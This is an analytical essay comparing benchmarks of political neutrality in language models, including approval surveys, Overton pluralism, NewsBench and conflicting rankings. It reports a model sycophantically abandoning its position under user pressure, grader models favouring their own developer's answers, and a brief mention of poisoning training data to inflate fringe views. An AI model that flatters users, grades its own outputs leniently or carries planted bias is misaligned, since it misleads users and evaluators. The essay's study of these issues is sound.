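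To decide which groups should count as sides, the researchers suggest an algorithm that picks a fixed number of positions from a survey of the population. With three positions and 900 people, any group of at least 300 with sufficiently similar views would be guaranteed representation. The algorithm counts how many people hold a view, regardless of its merits, so a popular falsehood could qualify. Stray also warned in the earlier essay that an adversary could add fake material to a model's training data to make a fringe view look popular.

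Every group that counts as a side gets equal weight, whatever its size. If 90% of people support a policy and 10% oppose it, each opponent has nine times as much influence on the result as each supporter. Stray and colleagues defend this as protection for minorities and allow for a proportional version where that seems fairer. Some critics think that treating unequal groups equally preserves existing injustice. Stray and colleagues reply that people also disagree about which side has more power.

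### A side that becomes harder to please

People's judgements of a model can change even when the model stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that its training data favoured the opposing party. The warning made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see ChatGPT as biased against their party. A stronger version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party, also made the conversations 28% less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't measure approval of particular answers, but a campaign against "biased AI" could plausibly lower approval too.

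Such a campaign could benefit the side that ran it. In the following invented example, group 2 starts rating every answer 0.15 lower.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Answer Y | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

X is the more balanced answer before the change, and Y is afterwards. The target has moved toward group 2 because its members complained more, and group 1 now gets an answer it likes less. If developers trained their models on such ratings, parties would have a reason to encourage their supporters to complain.

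Stray and colleagues don't address this incentive. They consider that one side might distrust AI more than the other, but the nearly equal scores for the balanced answers suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in their survey. They also cite the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. This could lower approval on both sides. In the 2025 essay, Stray thought that only 20% of each side might approve of the best possible answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

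Testers could correct for general harshness by comparing each group's rating of an answer with its rating of an argument for its own side. If both groups originally gave their own side's argument 0.85, each rated X 0.15 lower. If group 2 then lowers all its ratings by the same amount, that gap stays at 0.15 for both groups, so X remains the balanced choice. The correction fails if group 2 marks down only answers that include its opponents' views, as some participants seem to have done on abortion.

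### Facts inside disputes about values

The 20 issues exclude purely factual disputes, so a high score is not evidence that a model would handle a question about vaccine safety well. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth, but argue that most real controversies involve values. They expect each side to object to the other's misleading claims, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research.

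The expectation is reasonable for errors that hurt one side, but less so for errors that neither side notices or that both like, such as an invented poll showing that most Americans respect people on both sides of the abortion debate. Disputes about values also involve factual claims. One of the study's prompts is a challenge to explain how a $15 minimum wage benefits anyone, and a useful reply has to make claims about pay and jobs. The ratings don't show whether those claims are true.

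### What the definition settles

Maximum equal approval is a better-defined target for measurement than the "bias" in most company benchmarks. Testers can specify the statement that people rate, the population and the question that divides it, and then estimate approval with a known margin of error. The purpose, shared trust, is also clear, so someone who cares more about accuracy can reject that goal without disputing the measurements. Stray writes that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and this definition doesn't require them to be.

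But testers can't yet say how far a model is from the best possible answer, because they know only the answers they have tried. If someone wrote an answer that both sides preferred to all eight types in the study, answers now on the frontier could drop off it even though they hadn't changed. The data can support the claim that no tested answer did better with both sides, but not the claim that a model is 90% neutral.

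Hall considers massive surveys too expensive to run regularly. Stray and colleagues paid participants $2.25 or $3 each, a total of between $17,000 and $22,000, which a large AI company could easily afford for each major release. The researchers also suggest replacing some participants with simulated ones, but these would have to predict human ratings better than the grader models in Hall's research did.

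If the survey were repeated, a model's score could rise between two years simply because people had become more used to AI. To separate this effect from a change in the model's answers, testers could have the new participants rate some of the old answers as well.

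## The case for measuring against a declared standard

Maximum equal approval lets readers decide what a good answer is. A developer or government could instead publish rules for how a model should handle political questions and test whether the model follows them. Many critics of value-free science similarly want rules that separate legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones, rather than expecting scientists to get rid of values. Elliott considers developing such rules more fruitful than further debate about the value-free ideal.

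### Values as evidence and values as a standard of proof

Heather Douglas rejects the value-free ideal but limits how values may influence science by distinguishing two roles for them. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist rejects an experiment because it would make primates suffer. It has an indirect role when it helps settle whether the evidence is strong enough. Direct roles are acceptable when scientists choose projects and methods, but when they assess evidence, social and ethical values may have only an indirect role. A toxicologist worried about cancer may therefore warn people about a chemical with a 30% chance of being dangerous, but may not report the chance as 60% because of that worry.

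Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that the distinction is ambiguous. It might concern the logical role of a value or whether the consequences a scientist has in mind are intended or unintended. Douglas replies that it is mainly about logic. A more practical objection is that nobody can see a scientist's reasoning, and scientists don't always understand their own. Douglas answers that other people can watch how a scientist responds to new evidence. A scientist who never changes position either has extreme views about which errors matter or is treating values as evidence, and shouldn't be relied on in either case.

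This reply works even better for language models, because a tester can repeat a question thousands of times and change one detail at a time. The tester could ask for the probability that a minimum wage rise reduced employment, telling the model in some versions that the user is conservative and in others that the user is liberal. The user's politics is not evidence about employment, so the stated probability should stay the same. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests that many models would fail this test, since one sentence about the asker's politics changed their survey answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. This finding is close to Douglas's concern, but the paper tested coverage of viewpoints rather than stated probabilities.

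The probability also shouldn't depend on how welcome a conclusion is. A tester could invent a gun law and a study of its effects, then reverse the study's results. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 that the law made homicides fall rather than rise, and a study showing a fall raises it to 0.8, multiplying the odds by 4. The reversed study should divide the odds by 4, lowering the probability to 0.2. If the probability drops only to 0.33, the model has divided the odds by 2 and given the unwelcome study less weight. The starting probability should be close to 0.5, because a careful reader can legitimately doubt a study with a surprising result.

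A model that answered 0.5 to every question would treat both users and both studies alike, so testers would also need to check that its probabilities respond to good evidence. A model that passed this check and gave everyone the same probabilities could still write slanted essays. The test also doesn't settle how a model should word its answers. On Douglas's account, a model with the same probability behind both answers could perhaps tell one user that a wage rise "will probably" reduce employment and another that it "might", if the two users weigh the possible errors differently. A written standard would need a rule on whether that is allowed.

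### Publishing the rules

Elliott proposes three conditions for letting values influence science, which he describes in an interview, Justice Everywhere's *Values in Science & Science in Normative Theorising*:

- Transparency. Scientists should be as open as possible about their work and how values may have affected it.
- Representativeness. The values should reflect society's main ethical and social priorities.
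- Engagement. Scientists should involve other people with a stake in the research. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Society*, this can happen through citizen groups or formal consultation.

To apply the transparency condition to a language model, the developer can publish its rules for political answers, and testers can report how often the model follows them. Tests of the model's answers can't check the other two conditions, which concern the rules and the people who wrote them, because a model could perfectly follow an unrepresentative rule.

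In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder objects that transparency about values often gives people a reason to trust science less. The first major release of the Global Burden of Disease Study, in 1996, attributed 10.5% of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. Its researchers had given less weight to health losses further in the future, and more weight to losses in the middle of life than in infancy or old age. Without these two choices, the figure is 5.6%. Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that made a noticeable difference to the study's results. Even ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 possible versions of the study. No ordinary reader could work out how they differ, so disclosing the choices would only warn readers that the results depend on them.

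Daniel McKaughan and Elliott recommend a more demanding kind of transparency called "backtracking", in which scientists help non-experts see how the results would have looked with other values. Schroeder doubts that this is feasible in most research, but it should be easier for a benchmark. If testers publish every answer and grade, a computer can recalculate the scores for all 1,024 combinations of cut-offs and weights almost instantly. Changing what the graders look for would take longer because they would have to grade the answers again.

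### Using the public's values

Schroeder proposes that scientists base their headline results on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives, and present any analysis based on other values separately. Surveys, referendums or citizens' panels could identify these values. Schroeder would then "filter" out values that conflict with democratic equality, such as racist ones, and "launder" those that rest on false beliefs. If the public is split into two camps, there may be two democratic values. Scientific societies would do most of this work, so researchers wouldn't each need their own survey.

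Schroeder's difficult case is Sally, who is far more cautious about her health than most people. A study based on the public's values finds a pesticide safe. Schroeder thinks Sally should accept this as a basis for government policy, because her values counted in the process even though she was in the minority. But she has little reason to rely on the study when deciding what to spray in her own garden. Schroeder replies that she can look for a secondary analysis with a stricter standard, so she is no worse off than under the alternatives. Democratic principles may also require giving extra weight to the values of groups that have suffered discrimination.

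This reply is weaker for chatbots than for pesticide studies. Most users, like Sally, are making personal decisions, and few will look for a second analysis. A model could partly solve the problem by telling users which standard of proof it has applied and offering to use a stricter one.

Testers could turn the proposal into a measurement by surveying people about the rules. Suppose a rule requires a chatbot to give the main arguments about abortion without recommending a position. If most people in both parties endorsed the rule, testers could use it for the headline score. If half the public preferred a rule that the chatbot should decline to answer, testers could publish two scores, one for each rule. An advantage of surveying people about rules rather than answers is that someone judging a general rule can't be sure which side it will help in a particular case.

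The public might also endorse a bad rule. Schroeder argues in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* that scientists who consult the public and find its values morally unacceptable should sometimes ignore those values. An AI company would presumably want the same right, but if it could veto any rule it disliked, the survey would mean little.

### Covering the views that people hold

Overton pluralism is a standard that gives the public a large part in deciding what an answer should contain. It requires a single answer to include all the views regarded as reasonable in a society. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned it into a score. For each question, they calculate

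coverage = number of viewpoints the answer represents ÷ number of viewpoints in the reasonable range.

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all the questions.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who, as a group, roughly matched the country in age, sex, ethnicity and party. Of the test's 60 questions, 15 are political and 45 concern a wider range of subjects, such as work, religion and family. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on statements written by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

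The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also supported gun rights. An answer that represented only these two groups would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity, and would give the same answer 0.66. The table compares the models' results with three reference points.

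| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52, if it is the most popular one |
| Covering every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all scored between 0.35 and 0.41 when viewpoints counted equally. In the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question. The ranking also depended on which questions were used. DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall but lowest on the 15 political questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest.

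Low scores don't necessarily mean that a model left views out. The researchers define a viewpoint as covered when most of the people who hold it feel represented, but their cut-off is based on the average rating. If six people in a ten-person group give an answer 4 and the other four give it 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 2.8 and the viewpoint counts as missing. They also suggest that ratings in large groups may vary more, which would make popular views harder to cover.

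Covering many viewpoints doesn't guarantee their quality. The researchers count an answer as reasonable if it has some evidence in its favour or if large parts of the population agree with it, so popular falsehoods can qualify. They chose questions about values partly to avoid this problem. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also checking whether the views are valid, and notes that the target depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

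The researchers also tested whether a grader model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could replace the participants on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between its scores and the human ones, but each run replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models with Gemini's predictions, so this figure overstates how well Gemini would do alone. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came seventh with the participants and first with Gemini. Some reordering is expected because the human scores were close together, but the grader isn't yet reliable enough for developers to use it to choose between similar models.

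### Expert editorial rules

Experts, rather than the public, could write the standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, does this, and *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to political news. Senior journalists, policymakers and intelligence officials explained how they would judge particular answers. Forum AI turned their reasoning into written rules, and other specialists applied the rules to sample answers. The company then adjusted grader models until their verdicts were similar to the specialists'.

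The experts concluded that neutrality can't be judged without knowing what the user asked for. Their flowchart sorts prompts by type and applies different rules to each. The table gives some of these rules with invented examples.

| Type of prompt | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Write a speech against the carbon tax | Do it well; refusing is a failure of neutrality |
| Loaded | Why did the governor steal the election? | Correct a false premise, but don't overcorrect |
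| Normative | Should the voting age be 16? | Present the positions in a balanced way without steering the user |
| Open-ended | What should I know about fracking? | Don't use talk of "nuance" to disguise a one-sided answer |

An answer that satisfies the rules gets a verdict of "approximate neutrality". Judging answers against declared rules avoids a problem with the older tests, which can classify a persuasive essay as biased even when the user requested one. Both papers acknowledge that reasonable people could choose different rules.

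Two specialists independently applied the neutrality rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If about half the answers had passed, this would mean they agreed on roughly 86% of them. The grader's F1 score, which combines how often its verdicts are right with how many cases of each kind it catches, was 0.86 out of 1. Specialists agreed less about which side a biased answer favoured (0.65, slightly below Forum AI's minimum of 0.67) and much less about whether individual factual claims were true (0.39). On factual claims, they mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, which is the problem of inductive risk again. For example, they disagreed about a claim that "most states" openly say something about the UN Security Council.

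High agreement shows that different people can apply the rules the same way, but not that the rules are good. The same caution applies to another result from Goldfarb and colleagues, in which a grader with the experts' rules agreed closely with experts about which sources were bad (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance). Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which had to invent their own rules, scored 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison shows that capable models don't guess a standard they haven't been told.

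NewsBench has 3,135 prompts: 1,500 from places where people discuss politics online, 750 written by experts and 885 synthetic. The table shows the results for four models as of May 10, 2026. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Source quality (0–100) | Direction of biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 left for each right |
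| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 right for each left |

No model came first on every measure, and the columns are easy to misread. Claude and Gemini had almost the same share of biased answers, although the ratios in the last column make Claude look far more slanted. The ratios also leave out biased answers with no clear direction. Longer answers have more chances to contain a mistake, and Grok made about 19 checkable claims per answer while Gemini made about 11. Slightly more of Grok's answers than Claude's contained a false claim, but a smaller share of Grok's individual claims were false (3.6%, against 4.3% for Claude).

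Forum AI is independent of the four developers, but it used models made by two of them as graders. Claude Opus 4.6 graded neutrality, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 checked the facts, so GPT-5.5 helped to grade the measure on which it came first. Forum AI compared its graders with human experts, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but repeating the test with other graders would be a useful check.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. The researchers gave four grader models the same definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's policy, and had them judge articles about 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, although all four graders found Wikipedia more neutral than Grokipedia, which Grok wrote. When the researchers removed the definition from the instructions for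 a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings didn't change. They take this as evidence that their definition didn't favour Wikipedia. It also suggests that the graders mostly relied on their own ideas of neutrality, so giving a grader a written standard isn't enough to make it apply that standard.

### A worked specification

The following illustrative specification combines ideas from these sources. It is for a US agency that wants to offer the public a chatbot. No organisation has adopted it, and all of its numbers are invented.

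| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| What to measure | How often one named version of a model, with its default settings, follows each of four published rules |
| Prompts | 1,200 political questions: 300 factual, 300 directed (150 matched pairs), 300 loaded and 300 normative |
| Country and date | Questions that US adults asked in English between September and November 2026; the results expire after a year |
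| Expert judges | Specialists from both parties, who grade 300 of the answers independently |
| Grader models | Models from at least two developers, which grade the remaining answers only if they match the specialists well; results published for each grader |
| Public judges | 1,200 US adults, who rate whether the normative answers represent their views |

The four rules are:

1. On factual questions, the model's stated probability may vary by no more than 5 percentage points with the user's politics.
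2. On directed prompts, the model must carry out both requests in a matched pair equally well.
3. On loaded prompts, it must correct any false premise and answer the rest of the question.
4. On normative questions, it must represent every view that at least 10% of US adults hold, without recommending one. If a view depends on a factual error, the answer should mention the error.

The first rule is based on Douglas's distinction. The second and third adapt Forum AI's rules, with matched pairs like Anthropic's, and the fourth combines Overton pluralism with Schroeder's laundering. The agency would also survey the public about all four rules before using them. Suppose two models then get these scores.

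| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that follow rule 1 | 94% | 71% |
| Directed pairs that follow rule 2 | 88% | 90% |
| Loaded prompts that follow rule 3 | 76% | 85% |
| Views covered under rule 4 | 48% | 66% |

At these sample sizes, most percentages have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the models are indistinguishable on directed prompts. B has the higher average if all four scores count equally, but A does if factual questions count double, so the agency should look at the separate scores. A would be better for a chatbot that mainly summarises research, and B for one that explains ballot measures. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) likewise argues for separate measures of a model's central position, the range of its outputs and how many viewpoints it covers.

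### Who writes the standard

The main objection to this approach is that it moves the political dispute to whoever writes the standard instead of settling it. The 10% cut-off in the fourth rule is an example. Suppose the six viewpoints on gun control have the support of 61%, 12%, 9%, 7%, 6% and 5% of the public, and an answer represents the first and the last. It covers a third of the six views, but half of those above the cut-off. Supporters of smaller causes would want a lower cut-off, and a large party might want a higher one.

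Experts' rules raise the same problem. NewsBench lowers an answer's source score for citing state-controlled media. Wilde and colleagues put Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, in this category along with Russia's RT, but not the BBC or the US broadcaster NPR. There are arguments for this classification, but a panel from the Middle East might well choose a different one. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might set different targets, and that they don't know how different those targets would be.

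A government could also declare a standard under which an answer is neutral if it agrees with the ruling party. The rule would be public, graders could apply it consistently, and the measurements could be precise. So a declared standard can make a target measurable without making it worth aiming at. That is why Elliott requires representativeness and engagement as well as transparency, and why Schroeder filters the public's values. Neither approach produces a standard that everyone accepts.

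Still, a written rule is easier to argue about than a grader's unexplained verdict. Critics of the 10% cut-off can propose 5% and see which scores change. Two panels with different politics could also write separate standards. If model A followed the first panel's rules 82% of the time and the second's 77%, while model B followed them 74% and 70% of the time, an agency could choose A without deciding which panel was right. If the two standards ranked the models differently, the agency would at least know that its choice depended on a dispute about values, and which rules produced the difference.

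Critics can do this only if they can see the rules. Forum AI describes its principles, but its full flowcharts are proprietary, and it keeps its test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable, and the company could let critics inspect them once it stops using them. Keeping the flowcharts private is harder to justify, since a model that learned to follow good rules on new prompts would be behaving as intended.

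A model's score could also be labelled "follows Forum AI's news standard, May 2026" instead of "neutral". Kosher certificates similarly name the body that issued them, because authorities disagree about what counts as kosher and customers may trust one more than another.

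## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

The benchmarks often rank models differently, though their rankings would roughly match if they all measured a single quantity called political neutrality. In 2026, the same version of Google's Gemini ranked as the most balanced model in one test and the least neutral in another.

### Four tests and their results

Anthropic published the first scores from its automated Paired Prompts test in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the models' answers, including its own. The Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to give balanced information on political questions, Grok and Llama had their developers' system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so the test partly compared finished products with models that had no system prompt.

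Newer Claude models score closer to the top of Anthropic's even-handedness scale. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In October, its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that result. The site also ran its own 36 pairs through two of the models. Graders from other companies passed 34 to 36 pairs for each model, but a sample this small is compatible with true rates from 82% to 100%. When every model scores 99%, the test can show that none of them has an obvious fault of the kind it measures, but it can no longer rank them.

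*The Washington Post*, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, tested six models in June 2026 (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). It reused the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant and told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then sorted the answers by hand according to whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

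Vetto, a company that designs AI evaluations, built a test of long conversations. A language model played 54 people whose political views were spread evenly across left and right. In each conversation of 26 to 30 messages, the person repeatedly pressed the tested model to take their side. Four judge models checked the transcript against a list of rules, such as that the tested model should keep its opinions to itself and end with the position it started from. The tested model passed a check only if most of the judges agreed that it had fully complied.

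In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and collected about 146,000 usable texts in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers have not yet finished checking its grades against human ones.

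The table gives the main results. The Post's percentages for all six models come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Test | Who ran it | What the figure counts | Results, most neutral first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired Prompts, November 2025 | Anthropic, on its own and other companies' models | Pairs with equally helpful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 Maverick 66% |
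| Paired Prompts, October 2026 | Anthropic, on its own models | Same | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, 99% each |
| 30-word answers, June 2026 | *The Washington Post* | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%, Grok 4.3 40%, Claude Opus 4.8 43%, Gab's Arya 50%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, GPT-5.5 80% |
| Long conversations, 2026 | Vetto | Checks passed | Grok 4.3 72%, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% |
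| Swedish writing tasks, July–August 2026 | Bruinsma and colleagues | Issues, out of 107, on which at least half of the texts were neutral | GPT Chat Latest 77, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31, Mistral Large 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro 11, Grok 4.3 9 |

Some of the gaps are tiny, such as the one-answer difference between Grok and Claude in the Post's 30-question test. But the large conflicts are hard to explain by chance. Grok 4.3 is first in one test and last in another, and OpenAI's models are last in the Post's test and first in the Swedish one.

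### Why Gemini came both first and last

The Post and Vetto tested the same versions of four models, so changes between versions can't explain why their results differ. The next table adds two of Vetto's separate checks.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Post) | All checks passed (Vetto) | Equal coverage of options (Vetto) | Position kept under pressure (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% | 85% | 4% |
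| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 96% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% | 87% | 6% |

Without Gemini, the two tests rank the models in the same order: Grok, Claude, GPT. Gemini's results on the two tests are also compatible. In a single answer, it nearly always gives both sides, and when Vetto's simulated users asked it to compare policies, it usually covered each in similar depth. But it gave in when users kept pushing. One simulated user, a nurse in New York, wanted it to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first said there was no universally accepted answer, but by its twelfth turn it told the nurse, "You are absolutely right."

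The two tests may measure different things, as push-ups and a timed run do. The conflicting rankings show that the tests aren't interchangeable, so a government agency shouldn't compare one vendor's score on Paired Prompts with another vendor's score on Vetto's test. The tests could still measure something despite the conflict. It would be more worrying if two tests of the same behaviour disagreed, or if a test gave different results whenever someone repeated it.

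*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's even-handedness criteria to 11 models in 16 languages, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the main grader. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 99.6%, ahead of Grok 4 Fast (89.9%), GPT-5.4 mini (83.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (81.2%). Anthropic's test also had Gemini first and Grok second, but Claude ahead of GPT. The two tests used different model versions and prompts, so their similar rankings are mildly reassuring, though Gemini and Claude each did better with their own company's grader than with the other's.

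Vetto's test has no close academic counterpart. *PoliticsBench* (2026) also puts models through conversations with several turns, but it uses role-play to draw out their political values, on the hypothesis that this makes them commit to a stance. Vetto rewards models for not taking one. Vetto's ranking therefore remains one company's result. Vetto's four judges all ranked the models in the same order, although they were unanimous on only 55% to 66% of individual checks.

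*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* checks 56 AI benchmarks for discriminant validity as well as convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires tests of different things to give different results. Vetto's separate checks seem to meet this requirement, because keeping a position under pressure and covering options equally are different skills, and the models' scores on them are far apart. This is a reason to report the scores separately, since an average of 30% doesn't show that Gemini is good at one skill and very bad at the other.

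### Why GPT came both first and last

In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral prompt. A model that follows this prompt will argue for the euro, and the grader will label the text "only pro". Most of Grok's texts received this label on 50 of the 107 issues, while most of GPT's did on only two. So part of GPT's high score may reflect a tendency to avoid writing one-sided texts, even when asked for them. Under the expert rules in Forum AI's NewsBench, a model fails to be neutral if it responds to such a request with a balanced summary.

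The study includes a partial check on this explanation. When the prompts explicitly called for a favourable text, GPT complied 83% of the time and Grok 93%. But DeepSeek's rate was also 83%, and it was neutral on just 11 issues, so willingness to follow instructions can't explain the whole difference.

A simpler partial explanation for the Post's result is the length of the answers. In thirty words, a model can name one good argument for each side but has no room to explain either. Anthropic told the newspaper that Claude generally has more space for context. Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

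A critic of the test then repeated it on two of the models, removing the Post's instructions in stages, and published the results. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

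For the last row, the critic kept only the 19 questions for which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would probably answer "no".

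This is a strong objection to the headline figure. The Post's 80% fairly describes GPT-5.5's 30-word answers to those questions, but not its ordinary answers. The newspaper asked every question five times to check that the results were stable, but repeating a test under the same conditions doesn't show that the results would hold under different ones. The short answers are still informative, because they show which argument a model keeps when it has to drop the others, and a user who wants a quick answer from a voice assistant may hear only that one.

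### Tests that force a choice

Some tests don't allow a balanced answer. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report on one such test, run by the research and design studio Convovo. In October 2026, Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Local opinion made little difference to GPT's choices, and it picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

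OpenAI objected that Convovo had used an interface for developers and that people see something different in ChatGPT. Independent evidence supports this. In the last days before the election, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Such requests also seem to be rare, at least with Claude, where Anthropic found them in about 0.01% of US conversations during one week.

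A forced choice is therefore weak evidence of what most voters will read. It may reveal a tendency that also affects the model's choice of facts and examples, but Convovo's test can't show whether it does. Grok 4.3 was the best of the five models in Vetto's test at refusing to endorse a side, but it still answered "Flávio Bolsonaro" when a simulated user demanded one name for Brazil's presidential election.

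### When graders disagree

Even with the prompts and answers fixed, a score can change with the grader. Anthropic compared its main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two others on a sample of pairs. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of even-handedness verdicts and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are substantially more consistent than people.

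These percentages look better than they are, because graders often agree by chance when most pairs pass. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs, which is about the average for the six models, but choose them at random. They will both pass 81% of pairs and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%. An agreement rate of 92% is clearly better than chance, but 85% may not be. Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes, which is more likely for two models from one company.

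Llama 4's score of 66%, the worst in Anthropic's results, is also the one that depends most on the choice of grader. According to Anthropic's appendix, the Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed more over Llama 4 than over any other model, since GPT-5 sometimes passed vague replies that Claude failed. Claude's verdicts also came from the probabilities it assigned to each option, which aren't available for GPT-5, so Anthropic couldn't apply exactly the same cut-off to both graders.

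Amayuelas and colleagues found larger differences. They had three grader models judge the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9% of them and GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2%, a gap of 11 points, compared with 8 points between first and fifth place in Anthropic's test. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28 out of 1 for these two graders. The third grader, Cohere's Command A, passed its own answers about 13 points more often than the other two graders passed them. All three still found that models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change.

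*Poli-Bias* (2026), a benchmark on international conflicts, found that when the order of two answers was swapped, even a single grader gave the pair the same total score less than half the time. The researchers average the scores from the two orders to reduce this problem. Their two graders agreed more about which pairs were more biased than about how biased each pair was, mainly because one grader was more lenient. Rankings from a single test are therefore probably more trustworthy than the percentages.

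### The language and wording of the prompt

Nearly all the tests in the first table used English, and Amayuelas and colleagues' main result suggests that the choice of language matters. They asked each model to write about 14 topics in each of the 16 languages. For every combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten texts in favour of something, ten against it, and ten in response to a neutral request. They converted the texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell the favourable texts from the critical ones. The classifier then placed the texts from the neutral requests on a scale between the two.

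The researchers next worked out how much of the variation in these positions was systematic and what it was associated with. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. The effect of a language changed with the topic, so a tester could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed lean. English texts were more critical than French ones on immigration, for example, but more favourable on democracy.

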